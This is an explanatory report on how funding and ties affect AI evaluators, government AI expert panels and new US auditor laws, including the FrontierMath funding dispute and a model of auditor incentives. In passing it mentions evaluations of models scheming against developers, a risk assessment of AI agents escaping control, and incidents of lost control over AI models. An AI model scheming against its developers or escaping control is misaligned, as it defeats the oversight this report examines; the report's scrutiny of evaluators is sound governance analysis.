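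Philanthropic donors support evaluators because they worry about AI. An evaluator that kept finding no danger might struggle to raise money from them, which could push it towards alarming conclusions. Readers know which result a drug company would prefer when it funds a study, but they may not know whether to adjust the findings of a philanthropically funded evaluation up or down.

### What evaluators accept and refuse

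Evaluators disagree about whether to charge developers. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do without human help, takes no money from AI companies. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, asks for a fair market price, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Epoch AI relies mainly on donations but also does paid work for developers.

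| Evaluator | What it accepts from developers | Limits it has published |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Free model access and computing credits | Takes no donations from frontier developers' employees; promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | Takes no fees that depend on the result, and no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates; staff with a financial interest step aside |
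| Epoch AI | Payment for particular projects | Promises to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements on access to data |

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was previously open to donations from AI developers' employees, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now bans these donations, but the ban doesn't by itself rule out money from outside shareholders. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding and relationships with AI companies among the information METR sorts into six levels of confidentiality, some of it public and some open to only a few staff. Outsiders therefore can't be sure they know about every tie.

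METR takes no payment for its risk assessments of AI companies, but it still isn't independent of them. In a pilot study, it assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that needing good relationships with companies had affected the work. It gave them the option of a "silent exit" from the pilot and set a fairly high bar for objecting to their redactions. In some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim, and it removed some supporting details without telling readers. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, though METR didn't ask for their approval.

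The earlier auditor model applies here if *V* stands for future access instead of future fees. Giving up the fee doesn't reduce *d*, which is how much a more favorable report raises the chance that the company will cooperate again. METR was unusually open about the problem, but readers still can't correct for it because they don't know which claims are missing.

Apollo's ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the most direct reward for a favourable report, but a developer can still reward Apollo by hiring it again. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell safety products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents. It plans to offer them first to companies at the forefront of developing or using agents, some of which may also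 want evaluations. Its published ban on grants and investments doesn't cover product sales. Enron's auditors had a similar conflict because they also sold consulting services to Enron.

Apollo has kept the product team separate from its researchers. It has also reserved a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He has since become a critic of OpenAI, so his old job ties him to a developer but gives him no obvious reason to go easy on it.

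Evaluators have reasons to charge for their work. FAR.AI, another non-profit evaluator, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges so that it doesn't subsidise private companies. Epoch AI gives the same reason for setting its prices at or above those of industry consultants. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that donations may also be too small or irregular to pay for all the testing that people want.

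The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so a developer can't threaten its budget. But it needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, and it is part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. The institute also donates to METR, so the two organisations aren't fully independent checks on a developer.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to compare AI models. It measures ability, not safety, but the dispute over its funding is unusually well documented. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the organisation approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI provided money and technical expertise, and it owned the problems. It could see all of them and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI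 was still preparing as a separate test. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written agreement to share the problems with anyone else.

More than 60 mathematicians helped to write the FrontierMath problems. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contributors had to keep the problems confidential and couldn't even discuss them by email. Many didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work or would receive the solutions. Epoch AI had told some contributors that an AI company was involved, but hadn't named it.

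Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company in public. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record score of about 25% on the test. Epoch AI then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions hadn't mentioned the company, and the new one didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. Epoch AI confirmed both facts in January 2025, after the LessWrong post had drawn attention to the arrangement.

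In a reply to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the contract had prevented the organisation from revealing its funder, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI added in a statement that it could have told contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract therefore explains why contributors weren't told that the funder was OpenAI, but not why many were told nothing about the funding.

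OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. But even without training on a test, a developer can benefit from it by running it on many experimental versions of a model and keeping the changes that improve the score. OpenAI could do this whenever it liked, while its competitors had no such access. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke its promise. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said that he believed the o3 score was legitimate, but that Epoch AI hadn't yet verified it.

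If Epoch AI had disclosed the arrangement before the work began, mathematicians could have decided whether to take part. Disclosure in November 2024 would have come too late for that, but readers would have known to treat OpenAI's scores with caution, though not how much to subtract. The 50 problems with secret solutions are more useful for judging that, because a much higher score on the other 250 would raise suspicion. But the comparison can detect only a large advantage. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems and the two sets are equally difficult, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points. A smaller unfair advantage could still put one company ahead of another.

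Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish this information. Its *Funders* page now lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Our World in Data also notes beside its FrontierMath chart that OpenAI, whose models are among those ranked, paid for the test.

The page gives most donations to the dollar but doesn't say how much the developers paid. One commenter on the LessWrong post used job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. If larger payments tend to go with more bias, the missing sums would be the most useful to readers.

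### What evaluation reports reveal

Readers of an evaluation report seldom learn how the evaluator was chosen. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems published between 2023 and early 2025, and scored each from 0 to 2 on how fully it covered various topics. One topic, which they called "integrity", was how the developer or evaluator had chosen the people who did the work, and who paid them. Integrity had an average score of 0.15, the lowest of any topic, while the average for what the evaluation covered was 1.25.

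Only three reports, all written by developers, scored above zero for integrity. These mostly described arrangements with people hired to provide a human comparison for the model, not with the evaluators. All seven reports from METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute scored zero. Only seven of the 20 reports stated what access, computing power or time the evaluators had, so readers of the others couldn't tell whether evaluators who found no dangerous ability had made ten attempts or a thousand.

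A zero doesn't mean that an evaluator hid a tie, because the researchers scored only what was in each report and an evaluator may describe its funding elsewhere. One expert they interviewed suggested that report writers left out such details because they were short of time or thought the technical description was enough. The newest report in the sample dates from February 2025, before Apollo published its conflict rules, so practice may have improved. Evaluators could easily improve their reports by adding a paragraph on who chose the evaluator, who paid, what the evaluator received free and whether the developer could remove anything from the report.

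### Has funding changed any findings?

No published study appears to have tested whether an AI evaluator's funding affects its findings. The ICML study mapped who paid for evaluations but didn't test whether the results differed by funder. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 reports by developers with 248 outside sources and found that developers' own reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial. Because it compared developers with outsiders, it doesn't show whether outsiders who take developers' money are more lenient than other outsiders.

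The FDA researchers had thousands of votes to compare, many of them on the same drug at the same meeting. AI researchers have far fewer evaluations, and two evaluators rarely test the same model in the same way. If one evaluator reports less danger than another, the cause may be its funding, its methods or the access it received. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note that questions about evaluators' independence are hard to study with real data, because the answers depend on what would have happened under a different arrangement. They simulated how tests and markets affect each other, and treat the results as hypotheses.

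Researchers could still run an experiment. They could ask several evaluators with different funders to test the same model with the same access and computing budget, then have another team repeat a random sample of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. An AI model is in some ways easier to recheck than a chimney, because a developer can preserve the exact version that an evaluator tested. But this would work best for measurements such as how often a model completes a task. Repeating the tests wouldn't reveal whether an evaluator had agreed to a redaction or dropped an unflattering claim to protect its access. For that, researchers would need to see earlier drafts and the evaluator's correspondence with the company.

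## How do official AI expert panels handle members' ties?

Several official panels now advise governments on AI. The European Union's scientific panel of independent experts helps officials enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises research for member states. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the US president on technology in general, including AI.

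The European Commission set out the EU panel's rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) and *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), which invited experts to apply. The UN General Assembly founded the UN panel with its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The executive order *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), published in the Federal Register, founded PCAST.

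| | EU scientific panel | UN panel | PCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | The European Commission, after an open call (up to 60) | The General Assembly, from a list by the Secretary-General (40) | The president (up to 24, including officials) |
| Who funds the secretariat | The Commission | The UN, within existing budgets; states, companies and foundations may donate | The US Department of Energy |
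| Ties that bar membership | A job or contract with an AI provider during the term | A job in the UN system | None in the order |
| What members must declare | Jobs, consulting, research support and public positions over five years; current investments; patents; family interests | All financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest | Nothing under the order |
| Does the public see it? | Yes, on a Commission website | The resolution doesn't require it | The order doesn't require it |
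| Does anyone check it? | Officials review it and consult public information | The resolution sets no procedure | The order sets no procedure |
| What follows from a breach | Measures up to dismissal | The resolution names no penalty | The order names no penalty |

### What the EU bars and what it only asks about

A member of the EU panel may not work for, or have a contract with, any provider of an AI system or general-purpose AI model. A stricter earlier draft allowed the Commission to appoint only experts with no conflict of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025).

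The final rule depends on the kind of relationship an expert has with a provider, not the amount of money involved. For example, a professor who does a few days' consulting for a company that sells AI software to hospitals has a contract with a provider. Her colleague, whose laboratory runs on a large grant from a frontier developer, may have no contract because the university signed the agreement. Officials might disregard the professor's consulting, since the regulation covers only relationships that "could affect" an expert's independence, but the wording doesn't clearly extend the bar to her colleague. It also doesn't mention shares in a developer.

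The declaration form covers much of what the bar leaves out. Experts use it to declare support for their institutions as well as for themselves, including money from governments and non-profits with an interest in AI. They must also report investments of more than €10,000 in a single company with such an interest. They state whether they have held a post in which they "defended an opinion" in the field, so readers can learn something about their outlook as well as their income. But the form has no column for the value of a grant or consulting contract, so readers can't tell a travel subsidy from a million-euro grant unless the expert volunteers the figure.

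Officials decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the candidate or appoint her with restrictions, such as keeping her out of drafting or votes. According to the European Commission's privacy statement for applicants, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, also checks public information such as publications. This goes further than the FDA, which relies on what members report. But a publication list seldom reveals a consulting fee, and no equivalent of Open Payments covers AI companies.

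The Commission publishes members' declarations but asks search engines not to list them, so someone who searches for an expert's name is unlikely to find her declaration. The Commission also promises to keep each declaration public only while the expert is a member. Researchers who want to compare members' ties with their advice years later will therefore need to save copies now.

### The argument over industry ties

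In September 2024 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, urged the Commission not to appoint anyone with a conflict of interest. Its letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. Citing a recent European court judgment about a drug, it also warned that AI companies could get decisions overturned in court if the panel that advised on them wasn't objectively impartial.

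The group expected the Commission to find enough experts without ties easily. It suggested that, if the Commission couldn't, experts with ties should instead join the AI Act's advisory forum, a separate body that collects the views of industry, campaigners and academics. This is similar to how the cancer agency IARC uses invited specialists.

A writer in Tech Policy Press took the opposite view, arguing that the best AI researchers often have some contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to attack a model in search of weaknesses. The writer thought this needn't be a problem if a decent number of members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

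The Commission's final regulation excludes experts with current jobs or contracts and handles other ties case by case. This is closer to the second view, though it doesn't guarantee that most members have no past ties.

### Who sits on the EU panel

If the European Commission has applied its rule, no member of the panel currently works for an AI developer. The Commission's page on the panel says that most of the 60 members work in academia, and others in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. One member, Mantas Mazeika, is a researcher at the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026).

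Some panel members have ties to AI developers through past jobs or their employers' income. At least two, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, two evaluators that charge developers for their work. These four names come from comparing the Commission's list with well-known careers, so other members may have similar ties. A full count would have to use the published declarations, and it should separate former employees, people whose employers take developers' fees, and people whose laboratories take developers' grants.

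Such ties don't show that a member favours developers. The number of members with ties may also matter less than which members do the work. For each task the AI Office requests, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. A tie held by one of these three could influence an opinion far more than the same tie held by one of the other 57 members. The Commission must consider possible conflicts of interest when it chooses the three.

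### When abstaining counts as voting no

The EU panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. According to the preamble to the European Commission's regulation, sending one should require a simple majority of the panel's members. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, however many take part. If officials tell a member with a tie to abstain, her abstention therefore has the same effect as a no vote.

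If each member independently has an even chance of supporting an alert, the alert passes about 45% of the time. If ten members have ties to the developer that make each 10 percentage points less likely to support it, the alert passes about 35% of the time. If officials make those ten abstain, the alert needs 31 votes from the other 50 members and passes only about 6% of the time. Making them abstain would therefore help the developer much more than their bias would.

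Requiring a majority of only the members entitled to vote would solve the problem. The alert would then need 26 of 50 votes and would pass about 44% of the time. The panel's rules of procedure may also allow a "silence procedure", which usually treats members who don't object as agreeing. That could help, depending on how the rules treat members whom officials have told to abstain.

### Donations and nominations at the UN

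The UN resolution requires nominees to disclose their conflicts of interest and to keep disclosing them if appointed. The Secretary-General can therefore consider a candidate's ties before recommending anyone. But the resolution sets no standard for which ties should rule a candidate out.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Several AI developers could therefore have two employees each on the panel. The limit stops one company from dominating, but it offers little protection on questions where developers want the same answer. In the theory of expert advice discussed earlier, adding a second expert who is biased in the same direction as the first has no benefit.

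Companies can also donate to the panel's work, for example by paying for travel for people from developing countries. The resolution requires such contributions to be public. It has no similar requirement for members' own conflicts, so readers could learn that a developer had paid for flights without learning that it had also paid a member for consulting.

Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports the one documented dispute about a member, in which Ukraine supported the panel but raised a potential conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated. Under the resolution, members serve in a personal capacity, but the Secretary-General must also give due consideration to governments' nominations. An expert may depend on her government for her job or her laboratory's budget, and a rule that covers only ties to companies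 would miss this. The resolution is worded broadly enough to cover such ties, but it provides no procedure for settling a complaint about them.

### A council of AI's owners and suppliers

The White House named PCAST's first 13 outside members in March 2026, with two officials, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, as co-chairs. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) lists the members' companies. Sorting the 13 by the main business it describes gives this count:

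- Two lead or co-founded companies that build frontier models: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin of Google.
- Two invest in AI companies. Marc Andreessen's firm has stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, and Fred Ehrsam co-founded a fund for cryptocurrency and AI.
- Five come from companies that sell chips, servers or computing capacity: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell of Dell, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle.
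- Two run energy companies that stand to gain from data centres' demand for electricity: Jacob DeWitte of Oklo and Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems.
- Two have no clear stake in AI: David Friedberg, who invests in farming technology and biotechnology, and John Martinis, a physicist with a quantum computing company.

Eleven of the 13 members have a clear business interest in AI, though the article's title claims all 13 do. A narrow definition covering only the developers' own leaders would count just two and leave out Oracle, whose partnership with OpenAI is worth more than $300 billion over five years. The count of 11 also leaves out private investments and anyone appointed later.

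Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that the president had left out Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run xAI and OpenAI. Council members still have financial ties to both companies, because Andreessen's firm owns part of each and Oracle depends on OpenAI's business.

Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that nearly every PCAST member "has a direct financial stake" in the policies the council advises on, according to R&D World's *A science council without scientists*. The article also reports that Google, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to the inauguration of Donald Trump, who chose the members. Under President Biden, it says, 20 of the 30 members belonged to the National Academies. Industry membership isn't new, however. Su also served on Biden's council, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry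 Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*.

The White House had already defended its choice in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026), which called the members the nation's "foremost luminaries" and said that earlier presidents had also appointed industry leaders. This defense supports the members' expertise but doesn't answer Jones's point about their interests.

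The federal criminal law behind the FDA's recusals may also restrict some PCAST members. But the executive order describes PCAST's outside members as "distinguished individuals and representatives", and US agencies don't review representatives for conflicts. The law also may not cover broad advice on AI policy, because it applies only to a "particular matter". Its examples include contracts, claims and applications, as quoted by House Oversight Democrats (2025) in a letter about Musk's earlier government role.

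Disclosure can add little here, because Zuckerberg's role at Meta is already well known. Readers still don't know what the council would have advised without these interests, and PCAST, unlike an FDA committee, has almost no members without ties to serve as a comparison. The order also sets a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" that even a council without ties would have to work towards.

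### What the medical evidence implies

Medical evidence is most relevant when the EU panel judges a particular company's model. Deciding whether to issue an alert resembles an FDA vote on a drug, because one developer has the most to lose and members may have ties to it or its rivals. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. A tie to a developer involved in one of those incidents would be a good reason to keep a member from drafting advice about it.

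If ownership stakes are as closely linked to favourable advice in AI as they were at the FDA, the EU should worry more about a member's shares in a developer than about an old research grant. Its rule bars even a small current contract with a developer but lets officials decide whether to allow a large shareholding. This matters particularly for former employees, because AI companies often pay staff partly in shares.

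The medical studies are a poor guide to PCAST because they covered only ties that the FDA had allowed, many of them modest. A chief executive advising on the rules for his own company could easily be much more biased, but nobody can reliably estimate how much more from studies of FDA votes.

### Where the comparison weakens

An AI developer's preferred answer is often harder to predict than a drug company's, so readers may not know which way to correct for its influence, as with philanthropic funding. A frontier developer might want a panel to play down the dangers of AI so that the company can release models sooner, or to emphasise them so that governments adopt rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

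The pool of experts is also smaller. Much of what anyone knows about frontier models comes from work inside the companies or with their permission, so former employees and evaluators are among the few outsiders with first-hand knowledge. A panel that excludes them could lose more expertise than the FDA may have lost when it restricted members with ties. The EU filled 60 seats under its narrower rule, but it may still have lost some expertise. It also had to reserve four-fifths of the seats for nationals of EU countries and three neighbouring countries, and to take at most three people from any of those countries. Any gaps in the panel's expertise may therefore be due as much to the nationality rules as to the rule on ties.

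In a small field, the same people also serve on several bodies. Yoshua Bengio sits on the EU panel and has chaired the International AI Safety Report, a research review supported by about 30 governments. If the panel and the report reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two groups with no members in common.

The largest obstacle is the form of the advice. The UN panel will produce one summary report a year, or three in its members' first term, rather than thousands of recorded votes. A member could influence a report by softening a sentence or persuading colleagues to drop a finding, and readers couldn't tell from the published text. The EU panel does vote on alerts, but the regulation doesn't require it to publish how each member voted, only its opinions and recommendations.

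Both panels could make their members' influence easier to study by keeping every draft with a record of who proposed each change, and by publishing dissenting opinions. The EU panel could also occasionally assign the same question to two rapporteurs, one with past industry ties and one without, and compare the drafts they wrote without seeing each other's work. A few comparisons wouldn't produce a reliable average, but they could reveal large differences in what the two drafts left out.

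## Would the rules for outside auditors of AI companies correct for funder influence?

In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on outside audits of AI companies. Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to have an audit every year, while California regulates the auditors and lets developers decide whether to hire one. Both states let the developer choose its auditor and pay the fee, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. That condition rules out the most direct reward for a favourable report, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different auditor the following year.

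### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, the Act requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire a third party every year to check whether they have complied with its rules on safety frameworks. By requiring an independent audit, the Act goes further than the laws in California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

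In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will recognise and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Because the developer writes its own framework, the auditor mostly checks whether the developer has followed its own rules. A developer can make a good audit result more likely by writing rules that are easy to follow, much as a funder can narrow a committee's answer by narrowing its question. The Act limits this a little by requiring every framework to cover ten topics.

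The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a "financial interest" in each other but doesn't define the phrase. It presumably covers shares, but it can't cover the audit fee, which the Act allows, and it probably doesn't cover the auditor's hope of another contract next year.

The auditor has a legal right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. This is an improvement on voluntary evaluations, where an evaluator gets access only if the developer agrees. But the developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or to copy or keep documents. These limits protect secrets, but they could leave a second auditor with little to recheck.

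The report must describe the audit's methods, any important breaches and any conflicts of interest of the people who did it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details if it explains what kind of information it removed and why.

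A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. An honest auditor could therefore produce evidence against its client, so the client has a strong reason to prefer a lenient auditor. The Act doesn't penalize an auditor who overlooks a breach, doesn't require auditors to have a licence, and doesn't limit how often a developer can replace them.

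This system resembles the one that failed in Gujarat, where factories also had to hire an outside auditor every year. AI audits will probably attract more public attention, and auditors in such a small field have reputations to protect. But a bad report damages an auditor's reputation only if someone can show it was wrong. Whether a company has "substantially complied" with the Act is a matter of judgement, so an auditor could usually defend a generous finding.

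### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on 9 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the first, SB 813, a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for approving auditors as "independent verification organizations". Approved organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess. They must report annually any funding changes that affect their independence, and the agency must write procedures for suspending or removing organisations with serious conflicts of interest.

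No developer has to hire one of these organisations. But if someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. Developers therefore have a reason to seek a favourable audit. They will also help shape the standards, because the agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Competitors can stop each other from writing rules that favour one company, but they may all prefer lenient rules.

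The second law requires auditors to register with the state from January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. It probably doesn't cover tests of what a model can do, such as METR's.

Registered auditors may not audit their own work, so an evaluator that built a developer's monitoring tools couldn't audit them. Someone who worked for the developer on the matters under audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. The rule for auditors who go to work for a client is much weaker. An earlier version of the bill banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bans this only during the audit.

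The public register will show an auditor's qualifications and methods, but auditors don't have to list their clients or fees. The audit report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require the client to publish it. This is a pity, because the report must describe what the auditor couldn't assess and any important gaps in its access, which readers of AI evaluations seldom learn. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years, so the state can investigate a complaint long after an audit. The state can remove an auditor from the register, but it must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards in place of several of these rules.

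### A voluntary accord and a pledge

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Each company agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who will report to an independent committee of the company's board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord is voluntary and does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves.

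The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't cover who pays the auditor, who can dismiss it or whether anyone will publish its findings. Having the auditor report to the board could help if managers want to hide bad news. But directors have a duty to the company, so they may not welcome a public report that damages it.

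| | Illinois | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | It has promised to |
| Who pays the auditor? | The developer, but not by result | The client, but not by result | Not covered in the quoted text |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The client, from registered auditors after 2028 | No government appointment, so presumably the company |
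| Who can drop the auditor? | The developer, because the Act sets no fixed term | The client, because neither law sets a fixed term | Not covered in the quoted text |
| What does the public see? | A summary and a redacted report | A register without clients or fees | Not covered in the quoted text |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | The Act names nobody | The state may investigate complaints | A board committee receives the reports |

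Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator could watch live internal systems, which few outside evaluators have seen. She would also spend months alongside the people whose work she was judging, and might come to like them or want a job at the company. Better access could make her report more accurate without making it more independent. Unless the company gives up the power to choose her, end her stay or edit her report, she has the same reasons to please it as any other evaluator.

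Other governments are considering similar systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill introduced in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers who report to federal officials. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five approved organisations, whose certification would help a company in court. The essay also describes SB 813 as having failed, but this refers to a version that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. Newsom signed a version without that shield.

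### Why developers want to choose

Supporters of private verification argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They expect competition to raise verifiers' standards. But if developers are the customers, verifiers may compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, makes a more practical case in its report on third-party assessments. Its members want to bring in assessors at the times and to the depth "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". They see outside assessment as a supplement to internal safety work because a company's own staff know its systems best. Few outside organisations can do the work rigorously and securely. An assessor may need to see information that would help a competitor or someone trying to get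 around the model's safeguards, and a biologist who can judge a weapons test may know little about computer security.

There are good reasons for an assessor to have a contract with the developer. Without one, the assessor can't get confidential documents, and the developer should be able to hold the assessor liable for a leak. Assessors also need money for specialist staff and computing time. But none of this requires the developer to choose among assessors who meet the same security and competence standards, or to be able to drop one after an unfavorable report. A public body could approve the assessors, check their security and assign them, and each could then sign a standard contract with the developer.

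Based on the forum's categories, it seems reasonable for a developer to choose its own assessors when they *supplement* its staff by designing a specialised test or helping out at a busy time. This is private advice, like a factory's own checks on its emissions. Other assessors *confirm* the developer's claims or test the model with their own methods. If the public is going to rely on those results, the developer's choice of assessor is a reason to doubt them.

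The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for evaluations, covering access, pay that depends on the result, and recusal. Conditions like these could stop a developer from withholding information an evaluator needs, but on their own they wouldn't stop the developer from choosing a friendlier evaluator next time.

### What disclosure does in a typical audit

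Suppose a state has licensed five audit firms. A developer picks one and pays it the market fee, and the firm discloses this in its report.

Disclosure solves one problem by telling readers about unusual ties they might not know about. If the lead auditor used to work for the developer, readers can take that into account. The firm may also assign someone else to avoid embarrassment. Disclosure deterred this kind of tie in laboratory experiments, where advisers could turn down the conflict and lose little.

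The fee is different because the firm can't turn it down and still do the audit. All five firms take fees from the companies they audit, so disclosing the fee doesn't help readers decide which reports to trust. Suppose 30 of every 100 audits should report a serious breach, but auditors overlook half of these breaches to please their clients. Then 85 audits end in a pass, and 15 of those passes are wrong. A reader who somehow knew these figures could work out that any given pass had about an 82% chance of being correct, but not which 15 were wrong. Disclosing the fee might even make some auditors more lenient through moral licensing, where having disclosed it makes them feel entitled to favor the client.

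More detailed disclosure would help readers, because an auditor that gets 60% of its income from one developer has more reason to please it than an auditor that gets 5%. Illinois requires the report to list the conflicts of the people who did the audit, but not the firm's fee or how much the firm depends on the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, though it also argues that transparency alone can't give people well-founded trust in AI companies. Some of its authors work for Apollo Research, METR and an AI insurance company, so they have a professional interest in a larger role for outside review.

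### Changing one feature at a time

The earlier auditor model can show which changes would matter most. An auditor gains by *softening* a report, here meaning that it approves a safeguard without testing it properly, when

*dV* + *c* > *pF*

In an invented example, future audit work is worth *V* = $2 million to the firm, and a favourable report raises its chance of getting that work by *d* = 50 percentage points. Skipping the difficult tests saves *c* = $300,000. Getting caught costs the firm *F* = $5 million. Softening the report is then worth $1.3 million, so it pays if the chance of being caught, *p*, is below 26%.

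| Change to the arrangement | Softening pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|
| None: the developer chooses and pays | 26% |
| A common fund pays, but the developer still chooses | 26% |
| The auditor serves one fixed term and can't be rehired | 16% |
| The penalty doubles | 13% |
| The state assigns auditors at random, but the developer still pays | 6% |

Sending the money through a fund makes no difference by itself, because the auditor still needs the developer to choose it again.

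A fixed term, say five years, stops the developer from dropping an auditor early, and a ban on rehiring removes the auditor's hope of a second term. But under the table's assumptions, half of the firm's future work would come from other developers, who can read its reports and avoid a strict auditor. The developer also makes the first choice, and will choose carefully because the choice lasts five years. If the five firms' leniency follows a bell curve and the developer knows their records, it can pick a firm that is on average about 1.2 standard deviations more lenient than a typical one. A new auditor also has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

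Doubling the penalty reduces an auditor's temptation to go easy on a company, without changing who chooses the auditor. California's power to remove auditors from its register could work this way, because a removed firm can no longer do the audits that the law covers. But heavy penalties can make reviewers too cautious, as they seem to have done with credit ratings. An auditor might report so many trivial breaches that readers could miss a serious one.

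Random assignment has the largest effect here because developers can't reward a lenient audit with another one. It also prevents them from picking the most lenient firm. But the firm may hope to sell the developer other services. If those are worth $600,000 and a favourable report again raises the chance of selling them by 50 percentage points, the threshold rises from 6% back to 12%. A job offer to the lead auditor could have a similar effect. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction, whereas California's final law has a proper waiting period in only one.

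The ranking depends on why auditors soften their reports. In the example, most of the gain comes from pleasing the client. If instead skipping the tests saved $1 million and the hope of future work added only $300,000, random assignment would lower the threshold only from 26% to 20%, and doubling the penalty would lower it by more. The Gujarat experiment can't show which case is more realistic.

### Checking the auditors

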